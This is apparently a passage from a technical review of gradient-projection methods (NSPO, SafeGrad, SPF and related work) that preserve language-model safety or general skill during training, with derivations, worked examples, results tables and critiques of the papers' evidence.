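After each task, Saha and colleagues' method, GPM, passes a random sample of the task's examples through the network and decomposes each layer's activations. It protects the smallest set of directions that accounts for a chosen share of the activations' total squared size. On ten tasks of classifying digits with scrambled pixels, the share was 95% in the first layer and 99% in the others. GPM's average accuracy was 93.9%, compared with 82.6% for Orthogonal Gradient Descent and 83.6% for A-GEM. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell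 by an average of 3 percentage points with GPM and 14 with each of the other two.

The protected space grows with every task. Saha and colleagues found that five dissimilar image datasets used up 78% of the available directions. Once no directions are left, the network cannot learn anything more.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to correcting individual facts in language models. Such editing methods treat a weight matrix in the model's feed-forward layers as a memory. Its input, the key, encodes a subject and a relation (such as the host city of the latest Olympics), and its output encodes the answer. An earlier method, MEMIT, searches for a weight change that gives some keys new answers, with a penalty for changing the answers to others. AlphaEdit drops this penalty and projects the change with a matrix $P$, which the code computes once from the keys of 100,000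 Wikipedia facts. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in real data, so AlphaEdit treats any value up to $10^{-2}$ as zero.

After 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, 98.9% of AlphaEdit's changes had taken effect on a standard set of counterfactual statements, compared with 65.7% of MEMIT's. The model edited with AlphaEdit showed no loss on six tests of general ability through 3,000 edits, while the rival editors' scores had dropped toward zero by 2,000. But its score on facts about subjects close to the edited ones fell from 89.5 to 67.9, still above MEMIT's 51.6. The keys for these neighbouring facts may resemble $(0,1,1)$ in the example, since they share much with the edited keys and the sample only partly covers them. Fang and colleagues suggested that the same projection might improve a model's safety without degrading its other abilities.

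### NSPO: safety training inside the null space

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) put the null space to that use in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*. They presented the method, NSPO, at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

NSPO modifies Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the update raises the probability of the first two and lowers that of the others. In NSPO the reward comes from Llama-Guard-4-12B, a classifier that labels answers as safe or unsafe, and does not depend on whether an answer is useful. NSPO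 trains on about 11,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, 40% of the dataset.

To build the projection, Niu and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples from a mixture of general instructions, school mathematics and programming problems. They ran these through the model before safety training and recorded the inputs to its linear transformations. They then decomposed $KK^\top$ and discarded every eigenvector whose eigenvalue exceeded $5 \times 10^{-4}$. The eigenvectors that remained form $\hat U$. At each training step the code computes the GRPO gradient of the loss $\mathcal{J}$ for a weight matrix and multiplies it by the projection:

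$$\nabla_W \mathcal{J}_{\text{NSPO}} = (\nabla_W \mathcal{J})\, \hat U \hat U^\top .$$

The projection matrix stays fixed for the whole run and adds little to its cost.

Standard GRPO also includes a drift penalty, the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities and those of a frozen reference copy. NSPO removes this penalty because it pulls the model toward the reference copy, which is less safe. Niu and colleagues rely on the projection to prevent harmful drift instead.

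They prove that the projected step still lowers the safety loss. Write $A$ for the original gradient. The dot product between it and the projected gradient, taken over all matrix entries, is

$$\langle A, A \hat U \hat U^\top \rangle = \lVert A \hat U \rVert_F^2 \ge 0 ,$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. A step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the loss by about $-\eta \lVert A \hat U \rVert_F^2$, which is never an increase when the step is small enough. They also prove that projection cannot lengthen the gradient, so it doesn't make training unstable.

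As with OGPSA, the proof does not establish how fast safety improves. The term $\lVert A\hat U \rVert_F^2$ will be tiny if harmful prompts produce nearly the same activations as general ones, by the argument about $\delta x^\top$. The safety results make a tiny term unlikely for the two models Niu and colleagues trained, but the paper doesn't report what fraction of the gradient remains after projection.

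### How exact the protection is

Niu and colleagues conclude from $DK = 0$ that updates along the projected gradient do not degrade general capabilities. This holds exactly for the stored activations if the null space is exact and the weights move only inside it. It doesn't follow for benchmark questions outside the sample, and NSPO's null space is approximate even for the stored text.

If the 1,000 prompts averaged 100 tokens each, $K$ would have 100,000 columns, while the hidden states of a model this size have only a few thousand coordinates. That many inputs normally span the whole space, so the true null space contains only the zero vector. NSPO can train the model only because its cutoff treats small eigenvalues as zero.

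How much leaks through depends on the cutoff $\tau$. Expanding the output change along the eigenvectors gives

$$\lVert DPK \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{\lambda_i \le \tau} \lambda_i \lVert D u_i \rVert^2 \le \tau\, \lVert DP \rVert_F^2 .$$

The squared change in the layer's output, summed over all the stored tokens, is at most $\tau$ times the squared size of the weight change. With $\tau = 5 \times 10^{-4}$, this is a strict limit.

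The effect of NSPO's cutoff also depends on the amount of text. If we add a third stored input, $(0,0,0.02)$, to the three-coordinate example, the eigenvalue for the third coordinate becomes 0.0004. This is below the cutoff, so the direction stays free and the row change $(0,0,5)$ shifts the new input's output by 0.1. Storing each of the three inputs twice adds no new information, but it doubles the eigenvalue to 0.0008, which is above the cutoff. The code then protects the third direction too, and the projected change is $(0,0,0)$. Dividing $KK^\top$ by the number of inputs would have given an eigenvalue of 0.00013 in both cases.

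Niu and colleagues and Fang and colleagues both write the matrix without dividing by the token count. As written, the same cutoff becomes stricter as the sample grows. With 100,000 tokens, a limit of $5 \times 10^{-4}$ on the sum is a limit of $5 \times 10^{-9}$ on the average squared component, so a program that divides by the token count would apply a constraint 100,000 times looser under the same setting. Anyone who reuses the number should check which version their code computes. GPM's cutoff avoids the problem because it is a share of the total, and duplicating the data leaves shares unchanged.

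Niu and colleagues don't report how many directions survive, which would help here, but they do offer some evidence about leakage. They used t-SNE, which flattens high-dimensional points into two dimensions, to plot the hidden states that general prompts produce before and after training. With an exact constraint, the states for the stored prompts would not have moved. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hidden states for general prompts moved about as far under NSPO as under GRPO with the KL penalty, and less far than under GRPO without it. The weights moved further under NSPO than under either. These results fit a constraint that reduces interference without eliminating it, although t-SNE distorts distances and supports only rough comparisons.

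Saha and colleagues measured the unwanted change in each output more directly, by multiplying the accumulated weight change by an old task's inputs. These changes clustered more tightly around zero as the protected share rose. The same calculation on general prompts outside the sample would show how far NSPO's protection generalizes.

### Results on safety and skill

Niu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared NSPO with several other safety methods. The closest rival on general skill was BFPO (bi-factorial preference optimization), which learns from pairs of answers with labels for both helpfulness and safety. On the safety benchmarks the score is the attack success rate in percent, so lower is better:

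| Safety benchmark | Llama before | Llama BFPO | Llama NSPO | Qwen before | Qwen BFPO | Qwen NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 1.36 ± 0.30 | 0.64 ± 0.24 | 0.06 ± 0.09 | 1.28 ± 0.09 | 0.96 ± 0.31 | 0.29 ± 0.10 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.29 ± 0.17 | 1.86 ± 0.14 | 2.23 ± 0.24 | 2.95 ± 0.06 | 1.35 ± 0.05 | 0.52 ± 0.05 |
| HarmBench | 7.50 ± 0.41 | 4.16 ± 0.26 | 0.18 ± 0.22 | 13.83 ± 1.43 | 11.33 ± 0.85 | 0.50 ± 0.02 |
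| JailbreakBench | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 2.67 ± 0.47 | 1.33 ± 0.47 | 3.00 ± 0.81 | 1.33 ± 0.94 | 0.67 ± 0.47 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.15 ± 3.58 | 29.73 ± 0.96 | 16.81 ± 1.86 | 41.88 ± 0.85 | 34.31 ± 0.01 | 19.54 ± 0.01 |
| HarmfulQA | 1.89 ± 0.30 | 0.34 ± 0.08 | 0.12 ± 0.14 | 3.26 ± 0.30 | 0.74 ± 0.13 | 0.11 ± 0.01 |
| ALERT | 3.81 ± 0.22 | 7.22 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.05 | 8.62 ± 0.43 | 5.83 ± 0.30 | 0.81 ± 0.10 |

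On the skill benchmarks higher is better. MMLU and SuperGPQA test knowledge, AlpacaEval tests instruction following, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and the other three test mathematics and related reasoning:

| Skill benchmark | Llama before | Llama BFPO | Llama NSPO | Qwen before | Qwen BFPO | Qwen NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.79 ± 0.38 | 63.98 ± 0.38 | 63.64 ± 0.29 | 71.71 ± 0.36 | 71.72 ± 0.36 | 71.74 ± 0.36 |
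| SuperGPQA | 23.18 ± 0.03 | 23.18 ± 0.09 | 22.47 ± 0.01 | 27.72 ± 0.09 | 27.98 ± 0.13 | 27.68 ± 0.02 |
| AlpacaEval | 96.15 ± 0.64 | 97.20 ± 0.57 | 93.23 ± 1.01 | 94.35 ± 0.81 | 95.22 ± 0.74 | 94.33 ± 0.88 |
| GSM8K | 75.44 ± 1.20 | 78.32 ± 1.14 | 76.42 ± 1.24 | 81.65 ± 1.07 | 83.85 ± 1.01 | 81.96 ± 1.06 |
| MATH | 27.55 ± 0.05 | 28.10 ± 0.20 | 27.10 ± 0.20 | 74.80 ± 0.15 | 74.55 ± 0.03 | 75.05 ± 0.03 |
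| OlympiadBench | 5.70 ± 0.40 | 5.49 ± 0.01 | 5.00 ± 0.20 | 37.80 ± 0.24 | 36.35 ± 0.06 | 39.00 ± 0.02 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.37 ± 0.09 | 13.13 ± 0.05 | 13.43 ± 0.05 | 24.07 ± 0.08 | 24.36 ± 0.04 | 24.05 ± 0.05 |

NSPO clearly improved safety. Qwen's HarmBench rate fell from 13.83% to 0.50%, and the SORRY-Bench rate roughly halved on both models. Qwen's general skills were almost unchanged, with a MATH score of 74.80 before training and 75.05 after. Llama's general skills declined slightly. Its AlpacaEval score dropped from 96.15 to 93.23, and it lost about 0.7 points on both SuperGPQA and OlympiadBench. Niu and colleagues give the largest loss as 2.67% in their text, slightly less than the 2.92 points in their table.

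Incomplete sampling doesn't obviously explain the AlpacaEval loss, because AlpacaEval builds on the evaluation set of AlpacaFarm, the project that supplied the general instructions in the protected sample. GSM8K is used both as protected data and as a benchmark. The AlpacaEval and GSM8K scores therefore measure protection close to the sample, and the other five measure it further away.

BFPO beat NSPO on six of the seven skill benchmarks on Llama, and the two were close on Qwen. NSPO was much safer, with lower attack rates everywhere except PKU-SafeRLHF on Llama. The comparison is weak evidence about projection itself, because BFPO also differs from NSPO in its training objective and data. W-DOOR, which trains refusals and unlearns harmful answers, matched NSPO's HarmBench attack rate on Qwen (0.51%) but cut the GSM8K score from 81.65 to 57.85.

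Niu and colleagues describe the ± figures as standard deviations over three independent runs, but for GSM8K they match the sampling error of a single score on the benchmark's 1,319 test questions. For Qwen before training, that error is $\sqrt{0.8165 \times 0.1835 / 1319}$, or 1.07 points, the same as the figure in the table. At least some of the ± figures may therefore reflect the size of the test rather than how much results vary when the training is repeated.

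The evaluation could also have missed a loss of instruction-following ability or a rise in needless refusals. AlpacaEval here measures how often the model beats Alpaca-7B, a weak model from 2023, and scores near 95% leave little room to detect change. The benchmarks do not include IFEval, the strict test on which Sun and colleagues saw their largest losses from safety training. They also include no test of needless refusals, and a model that refuses too much would score well on all seven safety benchmarks. A null-space constraint should help least on harmless questions that sound dangerous, because their activations and those of harmful prompts are likely to share directions that the 1,000 ordinary prompts do not cover.

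### What the ablations support

The most informative comparison keeps the reward and the algorithm the same and changes only how drift is limited. GRPO without the KL penalty made the models safe but caused significant losses of general skill. Adding the penalty prevented most of those losses but severely weakened the safety training. NSPO, which replaces the penalty with the projection, kept most of the general skill and most of the safety gains. This supports projection more directly than the comparison with BFPO does. However, it is uncertain how strong a penalty NSPO beat, because Niu and colleagues give the penalty's coefficient as 0.1 in their main text and 0.001 in their list of hyperparameters. They also don't describe a search for the best value, so a weaker or stronger penalty might have given a better balance.

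They also varied the protected data, the sample size and the cutoff. The table below averages their Qwen scores over six safety benchmarks (all but HarmBench) and all seven skill benchmarks:

| Setting | Mean attack success rate | Mean skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.3 | 58.9 |
| Code prompts only | 4.4 | 59.2 |
| General prompts only | 5.4 | 59.3 |
| Mathematics prompts only | 4.9 | 59.3 |
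| Mixture | 4.5 | 59.3 |
| 512 samples | 4.1 | 58.8 |
| 1,024 samples | 4.9 | 59.3 |
| 1,536 samples | 4.8 | 59.4 |
| 2,048 samples | 4.5 | 59.2 |
| Cutoff 0.05 | 4.2 | 59.1 |
| Cutoff 0.005 | 4.4 | 59.1 |
| Cutoff 0.0005 | 4.7 | 59.3 |

Niu and colleagues recommend the mixture because it gave the highest skill average, though on Qwen it led general or mathematics prompts alone by only about 0.01 points. They also report that larger samples steadily preserve more skill at the expense of safety, but here skill peaked at 1,536 samples and the attack rate fell between 1,024 and 2,048. The smallest sample did have the lowest skill average, mostly because of OlympiadBench (36.4, against 38.5 with the larger samples), so using fewer than about 1,000 samples may be unwise.

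The cutoff results come closest to showing the trade-off the theory predicts. Tightening the cutoff a hundredfold raised the mean attack rate from 4.2 to 4.7, while the skill average barely changed. But even this increase is within the noise. The rows for the mixture and for 1,024 samples appear to describe the same trained model, since they list identical scores on all seven skill benchmarks, yet its mean attack rate is 4.5 in one row and 4.9 in the other.

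The ablations differ from the main results by even more. Qwen's attack rate on ALERT before training is 8.62% in the main results and 3.52% in the ablations. Its SORRY-Bench rate after training with the default cutoff is 19.54 ± 0.01 in the main results and 22.95 in the ablations. This gap of more than three points makes the reported spread of 0.01 hard to trust. No choice of data, sample size or cutoff in the ablations led to a collapse in safety or skill, which is reassuring. But the ablations don't establish that $5 \times 10^{-4}$ is the right cutoff, or that a cutoff tuned on one model will suit another.

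### Null spaces for hidden states

*DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the weights unchanged and instead adds steering signals to the model's hidden states while it writes. It first projects these signals away from the main directions that neutral prompts produce in the hidden states. On Vicuna-7B, this raised the average score from a reward model on a set of harmful and harmless prompts from 0.14 to 1.23, while the best earlier steering method tested scored 0.96. The guarantee for weight updates does not apply here, because adding a signal $u$ to a hidden state $z$ changes the next layer's output from $Wz$ to $Wz + Wu$, and $Wu$ need not be zero when $u$ is perpendicular to the stored states.

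## Removing the part of a task gradient that conflicts with safety

When a customer supplies the training data, gradient projection protects safety by editing the gradient from the customer's data. The methods that do this at every training step derive from PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues designed for training one network on several equally ranked tasks at once.

### PCGrad's pairwise rule

For each batch, PCGrad computes one gradient per task. It then compares each task's gradient $g_i$ with every other task's gradient $g_j$, one at a time and in random order. If their dot product is negative, it applies the projection formula to $g_i$, with $g_j$ in place of the reference gradient. Each comparison uses the partly edited $g_i$ but the original $g_j$. The optimizer receives the sum of the edited gradients.

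With three or more tasks, the order of the projections can change the result. Suppose the gradients are $g_1 = (2,0)$, $g_2 = (-1,1)$ and $g_3 = (0,-1)$. Projecting $g_1$ against $g_2$ gives $(1,1)$, which conflicts with $g_3$. Projecting that against $g_3$ gives $(1,0)$, which conflicts with $g_2$. In the other order, $g_1$ does not conflict with $g_3$, so it is projected only against $g_2$, and the result $(1,1)$ conflicts with $g_3$. One conflict remains in both cases, but with a different task. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) takes PCGrad's dependence on random ordering as a sign that removing the conflicting part may not always be the right idea. It also notes that PCGrad has no clear objective that each step optimizes.

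With two tasks there is no order to choose. If their gradients conflict with cosine $c$, the sum of the two projected gradients is

$$g_1' + g_2' = \left(1 + |c|\,\frac{\lVert g_2 \rVert}{\lVert g_1 \rVert}\right) g_1 + \left(1 + |c|\,\frac{\lVert g_1 \rVert}{\lVert g_2 \rVert}\right) g_2 .$$

PCGrad takes a weighted sum of the original gradients and gives the shorter one the larger weight. For the gradients $(1,-3)$ and $(1,1)$, the weights are 1.2 and 2, and the update is $(3.2, -1.6)$ instead of the plain sum $(2,-2)$.

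### SafeGrad's one-sided rule

SafeGrad, the method of Yi and colleagues, edits only the customer's gradient. The provider keeps a small set of harmful prompts (100 by default), and each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of the customer's data and compute its gradient $g_u$.
2. Draw a batch of the harmful prompts and compute the safety gradient $g_s$.
3. If $g_u \cdot g_s$ is negative, subtract from $g_u$ its component along $g_s$. Otherwise leave $g_u$ alone.
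4. Add $\rho\, g_s$ to the result, where $\rho$ is 1 by default, and update the weights.

The usual safety loss would be cross-entropy on written refusals, which rewards the model for assigning high probability to each token of the refusal. SafeGrad instead uses the KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and those of the model in training:

$$L_s(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,P_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right],$$

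where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $x$ for a prompt in the safety set. This loss compares the whole distribution over tokens, so each example contains more information about how the original model behaves.

### What SafeGrad achieved

Yi and colleagues built customer datasets of 1,000 examples, mostly from an ordinary task, with a varying share of harmful question-and-answer pairs. They trained LoRA adapters for ten passes, then tested the model on 1,000 held-out harmful prompts. The harmful score is the percentage of its answers that the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B flags as unsafe.

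The table gives harmful scores for Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, after it was trained to label the sentiment of film reviews. SafeInstr mixes 100 safety examples into the customer's data. Lisa alternates between training on safety data and on the customer's data, and penalizes drift. BESA trains a secret trigger that switches refusals on, and the provider adds it to prompts at run time. PTST leaves the safety instructions out of the prompt during training and restores them afterwards.

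| Method | Mean task accuracy | Mean harmful score | 5% harmful | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 94.29 | 49.36 | 34.90 | 51.00 | 53.00 | 54.10 | 53.80 |
| Lisa | 94.08 | 32.84 | 13.10 | 26.80 | 36.50 | 43.30 | 44.50 |
| SafeInstr | 94.22 | 22.84 | 3.10 | 16.70 | 24.20 | 32.70 | 37.50 |
| BESA | 93.58 | 15.16 | 5.00 | 11.10 | 17.00 | 20.20 | 22.50 |
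| PTST | 93.39 | 11.70 | 3.70 | 7.30 | 13.60 | 14.20 | 19.70 |
| SafeGrad | 93.71 | 4.02 | 3.30 | 3.90 | 4.30 | 4.40 | 4.20 |

With 5% harmful data, mixing in safety examples worked as well as SafeGrad. As the harmful share grew, SafeGrad's harmfulness score barely changed, while every other method's rose steeply. SafeGrad lowered task accuracy by about half a point.

The result carried over to two other models on the same task. SafeGrad's mean harmful score was 2.92 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against 53.06 for plain fine-tuning, and 5.78 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, against 45.52. The result also held for sorting news articles by topic (3.86 against 42.00) and school mathematics (3.80 against 33.22). In mathematics, SafeGrad was also more accurate than plain fine-tuning, at 66.2% against 60.0%. Yi and colleagues don't explain why, but the safety constraint may have stopped the harmful examples from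 interfering with the mathematics.

Ten safety examples were enough when the method used the KL loss. With 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 examples, the harmful scores were 4.60, 3.50, 3.70, 3.90 and 3.90, respectively. With cross-entropy on refusals instead, 10 examples gave a harmful score of 31.50, and the method needed at least 100 to reach comparable safety.

The tests probably make SafeGrad look better than it is, for two reasons. The harmful training data, safety examples and test prompts all come from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions, or an enriched version of it, so the safety examples resemble the test prompts unusually closely. The results also start at 5% harmful data, so they don't show how SafeGrad performs when a customer's data is harmless.

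### Surgery as a change of weight

Because SafeGrad also adds the safety gradient to the update, surgery has a simpler description, which Yi and colleagues do not derive. When the two gradients conflict with cosine $c$, the component that surgery removes from $g_u$ is $-|c|\,(\lVert g_u\rVert / \lVert g_s\rVert)\, g_s$. Subtracting it is the same as adding more of $g_s$, so the update is

$$g_u' + \rho\, g_s = g_u + \left(\rho + |c|\,\frac{\lVert g_u \rVert}{\lVert g_s \rVert}\right) g_s .$$

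This update is a weighted sum of the two gradients with a larger safety weight. If the gradients have equal length and their cosine is −0.16, the strongest conflict Yi and colleagues measured, the safety weight rises from 1 to 1.16. At the cosine of −0.05 they measured with 25% harmful data, it rises to 1.05.

Such small increases would be hard to detect. When Yi and colleagues raised $\rho$ from 0.5 to 100, the harmful score fell only from 4.40 to about 3.40, and task accuracy fell from 93.92 to 92.78. Surgery can therefore make a large difference only if the customer's gradient is much longer than the safety gradient. At a cosine of −0.05, the customer's gradient would have to be twenty times as long to double the safety weight.

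The KL loss makes such ratios likely early in training. At the first step the model is identical to the reference copy, so the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. The customer's gradient therefore has nothing to conflict with and is used unchanged. For some steps afterwards the KL gradient stays small, and the formula gives it a large extra weight.

A model with two parameters shows how this differs from a fixed weight. Suppose the KL loss is $2d_1^2$, where $d_1$ is the distance the first parameter has moved, so its gradient is $(4d_1, 0)$. Suppose also that the customer's gradient stays at $(1,1)$ and the step size is 0.1.

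- The first step moves both weights by −0.1. The KL gradient becomes $(-0.4, 0)$, which conflicts with $(1,1)$.
- With a plain sum and $\rho = 1$, the first weight keeps drifting until $d_1 = -0.25$, where the two pulls cancel.
- With surgery, the customer's pull on the first weight disappears, and the KL gradient brings that weight back toward zero.
- The second weight, which does not affect safety here, moves equally fast in both cases.

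Increasing the fixed weight $\rho$ shrinks the drift to $0.25/\rho$, but if $\rho$ exceeds 5, the steps overshoot and training diverges. The plain sum therefore cannot hold the drift below 0.05 at this step size, while surgery can. An optimizer such as AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step, would change these limits.

In this example, the conflict arises because the KL gradient points back toward the original weights, not because the customer's data is harmful. Near the starting point, any data that changes the model's answers to the safety prompts will tend to produce the same conflict. This makes the cosine of 0.02 that Yi and colleagues report on clean data hard to interpret, because they don't say which loss or training step their cosines come from.

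### Which part of SafeGrad does the work

SafeGrad combines surgery, the KL loss and a safety gradient at every step. The nearest thing to a test of surgery without the KL loss is a run that Yi and colleagues included in their comparison of computing costs, apparently at 20% harmful data:

| Training method | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 54.10 | 94.38 |
| Mixing in safety examples (SafeInstr) | 32.70 | 93.81 |
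| Surgery with cross-entropy on refusals | 11.70 | 93.69 |
| Surgery with the KL loss | 4.40 | 93.46 |

The last two rows show that the KL loss helps. Much of the drop from 32.70 to 11.70 could come from SafeGrad giving safety more weight than SafeInstr does, rather than from surgery. SafeInstr adds 100 safety examples to 1,000 customer examples, so safety gets roughly a tenth of the customer data's weight. SafeGrad computes a separate safety gradient at every step and adds it with a weight of 1.

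Yi and colleagues do not report a run with the KL loss and the same $\rho$ but without surgery. That run would settle the matter, and anyone with a working SafeGrad implementation can do it by skipping step 3.

### The case for tuning the weights instead

Researchers in multi-task learning have raised the same doubt about gradient surgery in general. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared PCGrad and several similar optimizers with simply adding up the task losses with equal weights. When training with the plain sum, they used standard methods against overfitting, such as early stopping and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). On a two-task digit problem, the confidence intervals from ten runs overlapped for all the methods. Across their image-labelling and reinforcement-learning tests, no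 specialized optimizer consistently beat the plain sum. Kurin and colleagues suggest that these optimizers work partly as regularizers, reducing overfitting rather than resolving a conflict between tasks.

*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) similarly found that a weighted sum with well-chosen weights matched the specialized optimizers on a range of language and vision tasks, both in fitting the training data and in generalizing. It attributed part of the optimizers' apparent advantage to poorly tuned baselines in earlier research. SafeGrad's comparison with SafeInstr is open to the same criticism because it used a single mixing ratio.

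One objection to weighted sums is that they cannot reach every trade-off between tasks. The Pareto front is the set of models for which no task's loss can fall without another's rising, and a weighted sum with fixed weights misses any part of the front that bends inward. *AutoScale* (2025) acknowledges this limit but cites several large experiments in which weighted sums did at least as well as specialized optimizers.

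The cost of finding the weights is a better argument for surgery, because it normally takes several complete training runs. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that the best weights stay fairly consistent as a network gets deeper or wider, so a developer could search on a small model and reuse the result. A fine-tuning service has a harder problem, since the data changes with every customer and the provider doesn't know how much of it is harmful. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a weighted sum on four kinds of task and found that the range of acceptable weights differed greatly between tasks, with some ranges barely overlapping. (Their formula attaches the weight to the safety loss, but they report that raising it improved the task and damaged safety, so they have probably swapped the labels somewhere.)

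Surgery needs no such search, because at every step it recomputes the extra weight in the formula, $|c|\,\lVert g_u\rVert/\lVert g_s\rVert$, which is the weight that leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order. This is an advantage over a fixed weight, but any larger weight also avoids updating along harmful directions. The advantage is therefore more modest than Zhang and colleagues claim when they write that methods with a safety term in the loss cannot avoid such updates.

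Yu and colleagues give a theoretical defense of PCGrad, but it is weak at the cosines measured in language models. They prove that one PCGrad step lowers the summed loss at least as much as an ordinary step if the gradients conflict strongly enough, their lengths differ enough, the loss curves sharply and the step is large. Their conditions imply that the longer gradient must be about $4/|c|$ times as long as the shorter one, where $c$ is the cosine between them. This ratio is 25 at a cosine of −0.16 and 80 at −0.05. The step size must also exceed $2/L$, where $L$ bounds how quickly the gradient of the summed loss changes. Their proof that PCGrad converges assumes a step of at most $1/L$, so the two results never apply to the same step. The conditions for the first result are sufficient but not necessary, so PCGrad may still help when they are not met.

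### One safety example per step

Zhang and colleagues' method, Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning (SPF), gives a cleaner test of surgery because it never adds the safety gradient to the update. The training code computes the customer's gradient on a batch of 64 examples and the safety gradient on a single fixed example, a question about bypassing safety checks with a one-line refusal. If the dot product of the two gradients is zero or positive, the customer's gradient passes unchanged. If it is negative, the code edits the gradient one weight matrix at a time:

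1. Arrange the safety gradient for that matrix as a matrix $G_s$ and compute its singular value decomposition, which splits it into perpendicular directions ordered by size.
2. Stack the top $k$ left singular vectors as the columns of $U$. Zhang and colleagues use a $k$ of about 10 because their measurements put most of a safety gradient's size in that few directions.
3. Replace the customer's gradient $G_u$ with $G_u - U U^\top G_u$.

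This removes more than SafeGrad's projection does. Take a single matrix with

$$G_s = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_u = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The dot product is −1, so the gradients conflict. SafeGrad's rule adds half of $G_s$ to $G_u$, which changes the first row to $(-1.5, 1.5)$. SPF with $k=1$ finds $U = (1,0)^\top$ and sets the whole first row to zero. Both results have a zero dot product with $G_s$, but the SPF step cannot change the first coordinate of the layer's output for any input. NSPO, the null-space method for safety training, multiplies the gradient on the right, which protects a set of inputs.

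The extra removal is still small in a large model. With $k = 10$ and matrices of 4,096 rows, SPF restricts about 0.24% of each matrix's degrees of freedom. However, SPF tests for conflict across the whole model and, if it finds one, projects the gradient in every matrix. If the customer's gradient would have improved safety in a given matrix, SPF removes that improvement too.

Zhang and colleagues trained three open models for five passes over each dataset. The attack success rates are percentages. The task score is exact-match accuracy for mathematics and word overlap with the reference answer for database queries.

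| Model | Training data | Attack rate before | Attack rate, plain | Attack rate, SPF | Task score, plain | Task score, SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 harmful examples | 1.5 | 95.5 | 1.9 | n/a | n/a |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 1.5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Database queries | 1.5 | 28.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 98.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 harmful examples | 23.6 | 98.5 | 24.0 | n/a | n/a |
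| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 23.6 | 29.4 | 1.8 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Database queries | 23.6 | 34.5 | 4.2 | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 harmful examples | 12.1 | 98.8 | 12.4 | n/a | n/a |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 12.1 | 14.5 | 0.3 | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Database queries | 12.1 | 21.8 | 1.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

As hoped, each model trained on harmful data with SPF ended at its original attack rate. Models trained on the other data unexpectedly became much safer than they were before training. Mistral complied with 23.6% of harmful requests before training and 1.8% after learning school mathematics with SPF. DRA, a strong automated jailbreak attack, succeeded 92.5% of the time against the original Mistral and 16.4% of the time against the SPF model trained on database queries.

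Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement in safety to the selective rule. It leaves steps that agree with the safety gradient unchanged and removes the harmful part of those that conflict, so over a long run the safety loss can only fall, apart from effects of the loss's curvature. That could produce some improvement, but one this large is surprising when the gradient comes only from mathematics or database queries. The model may also have become more likely to refuse in general, since the protected loss rewards one short refusal. The benchmarks would not show this, because none of them includes harmless questions that sound dangerous.

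Three different generic safety examples and an average over 64 varied ones gave nearly identical attack rates in every category. Examples tied to one kind of harm, such as breaking into a wireless network, protected well against that kind but less reliably against others. Zhang and colleagues recommend setting $k$, the number of directions, to between 10 and 20. Attack rates were already near zero at 10, and the mathematics score dropped noticeably at 100 or more.

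They also compared SPF with other defences on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples. Plain fine-tuning gave an attack rate of 97.4%. Mixing in safety examples gave 29.4%, Lisa gave 12.6%, and DeepAlign, which trains the model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening, gave 1.5%. SPF gave 0.0% and kept the highest mathematics score of the defended models, 84.7%. The comparison does not include SafeGrad or PCGrad, so it doesn't show which projection rule is best. It does support the claim that removing part of the customer's gradient can preserve safety even when the safety gradient is never added to the update.

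### A coin toss between safety and the task

*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) uses projection for a different purpose. In its setting, the customer data is harmless and the attacker acts after training, either by using a jailbreak or by switching off the few neurons on which refusals depend. NeuronGuard finds those neurons with a simple classifier at each layer and repeats the search every 200 steps. Its safety loss trains the model to refuse both with the neurons working and with them set to zero, and a KL term keeps the two sets of output probabilities close.

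The safety loss asks for large changes to the model, so it can damage the customer's task. When the gradients conflict, NeuronGuard therefore picks one of the two at random, projects it against the other and adds the two together. The table sets this rule beside the others:

| Method | Gradient edited on conflict | Safety gradient added to the update? | Source of the safety gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
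| PCGrad | Every task's | Yes, if safety is one of the tasks | A batch from the task |
| SafeGrad | Customer's only | Yes, with weight $\rho$ | A batch from 100 harmful prompts |
| SPF | Customer's only, in each weight matrix | No | One fixed refusal |
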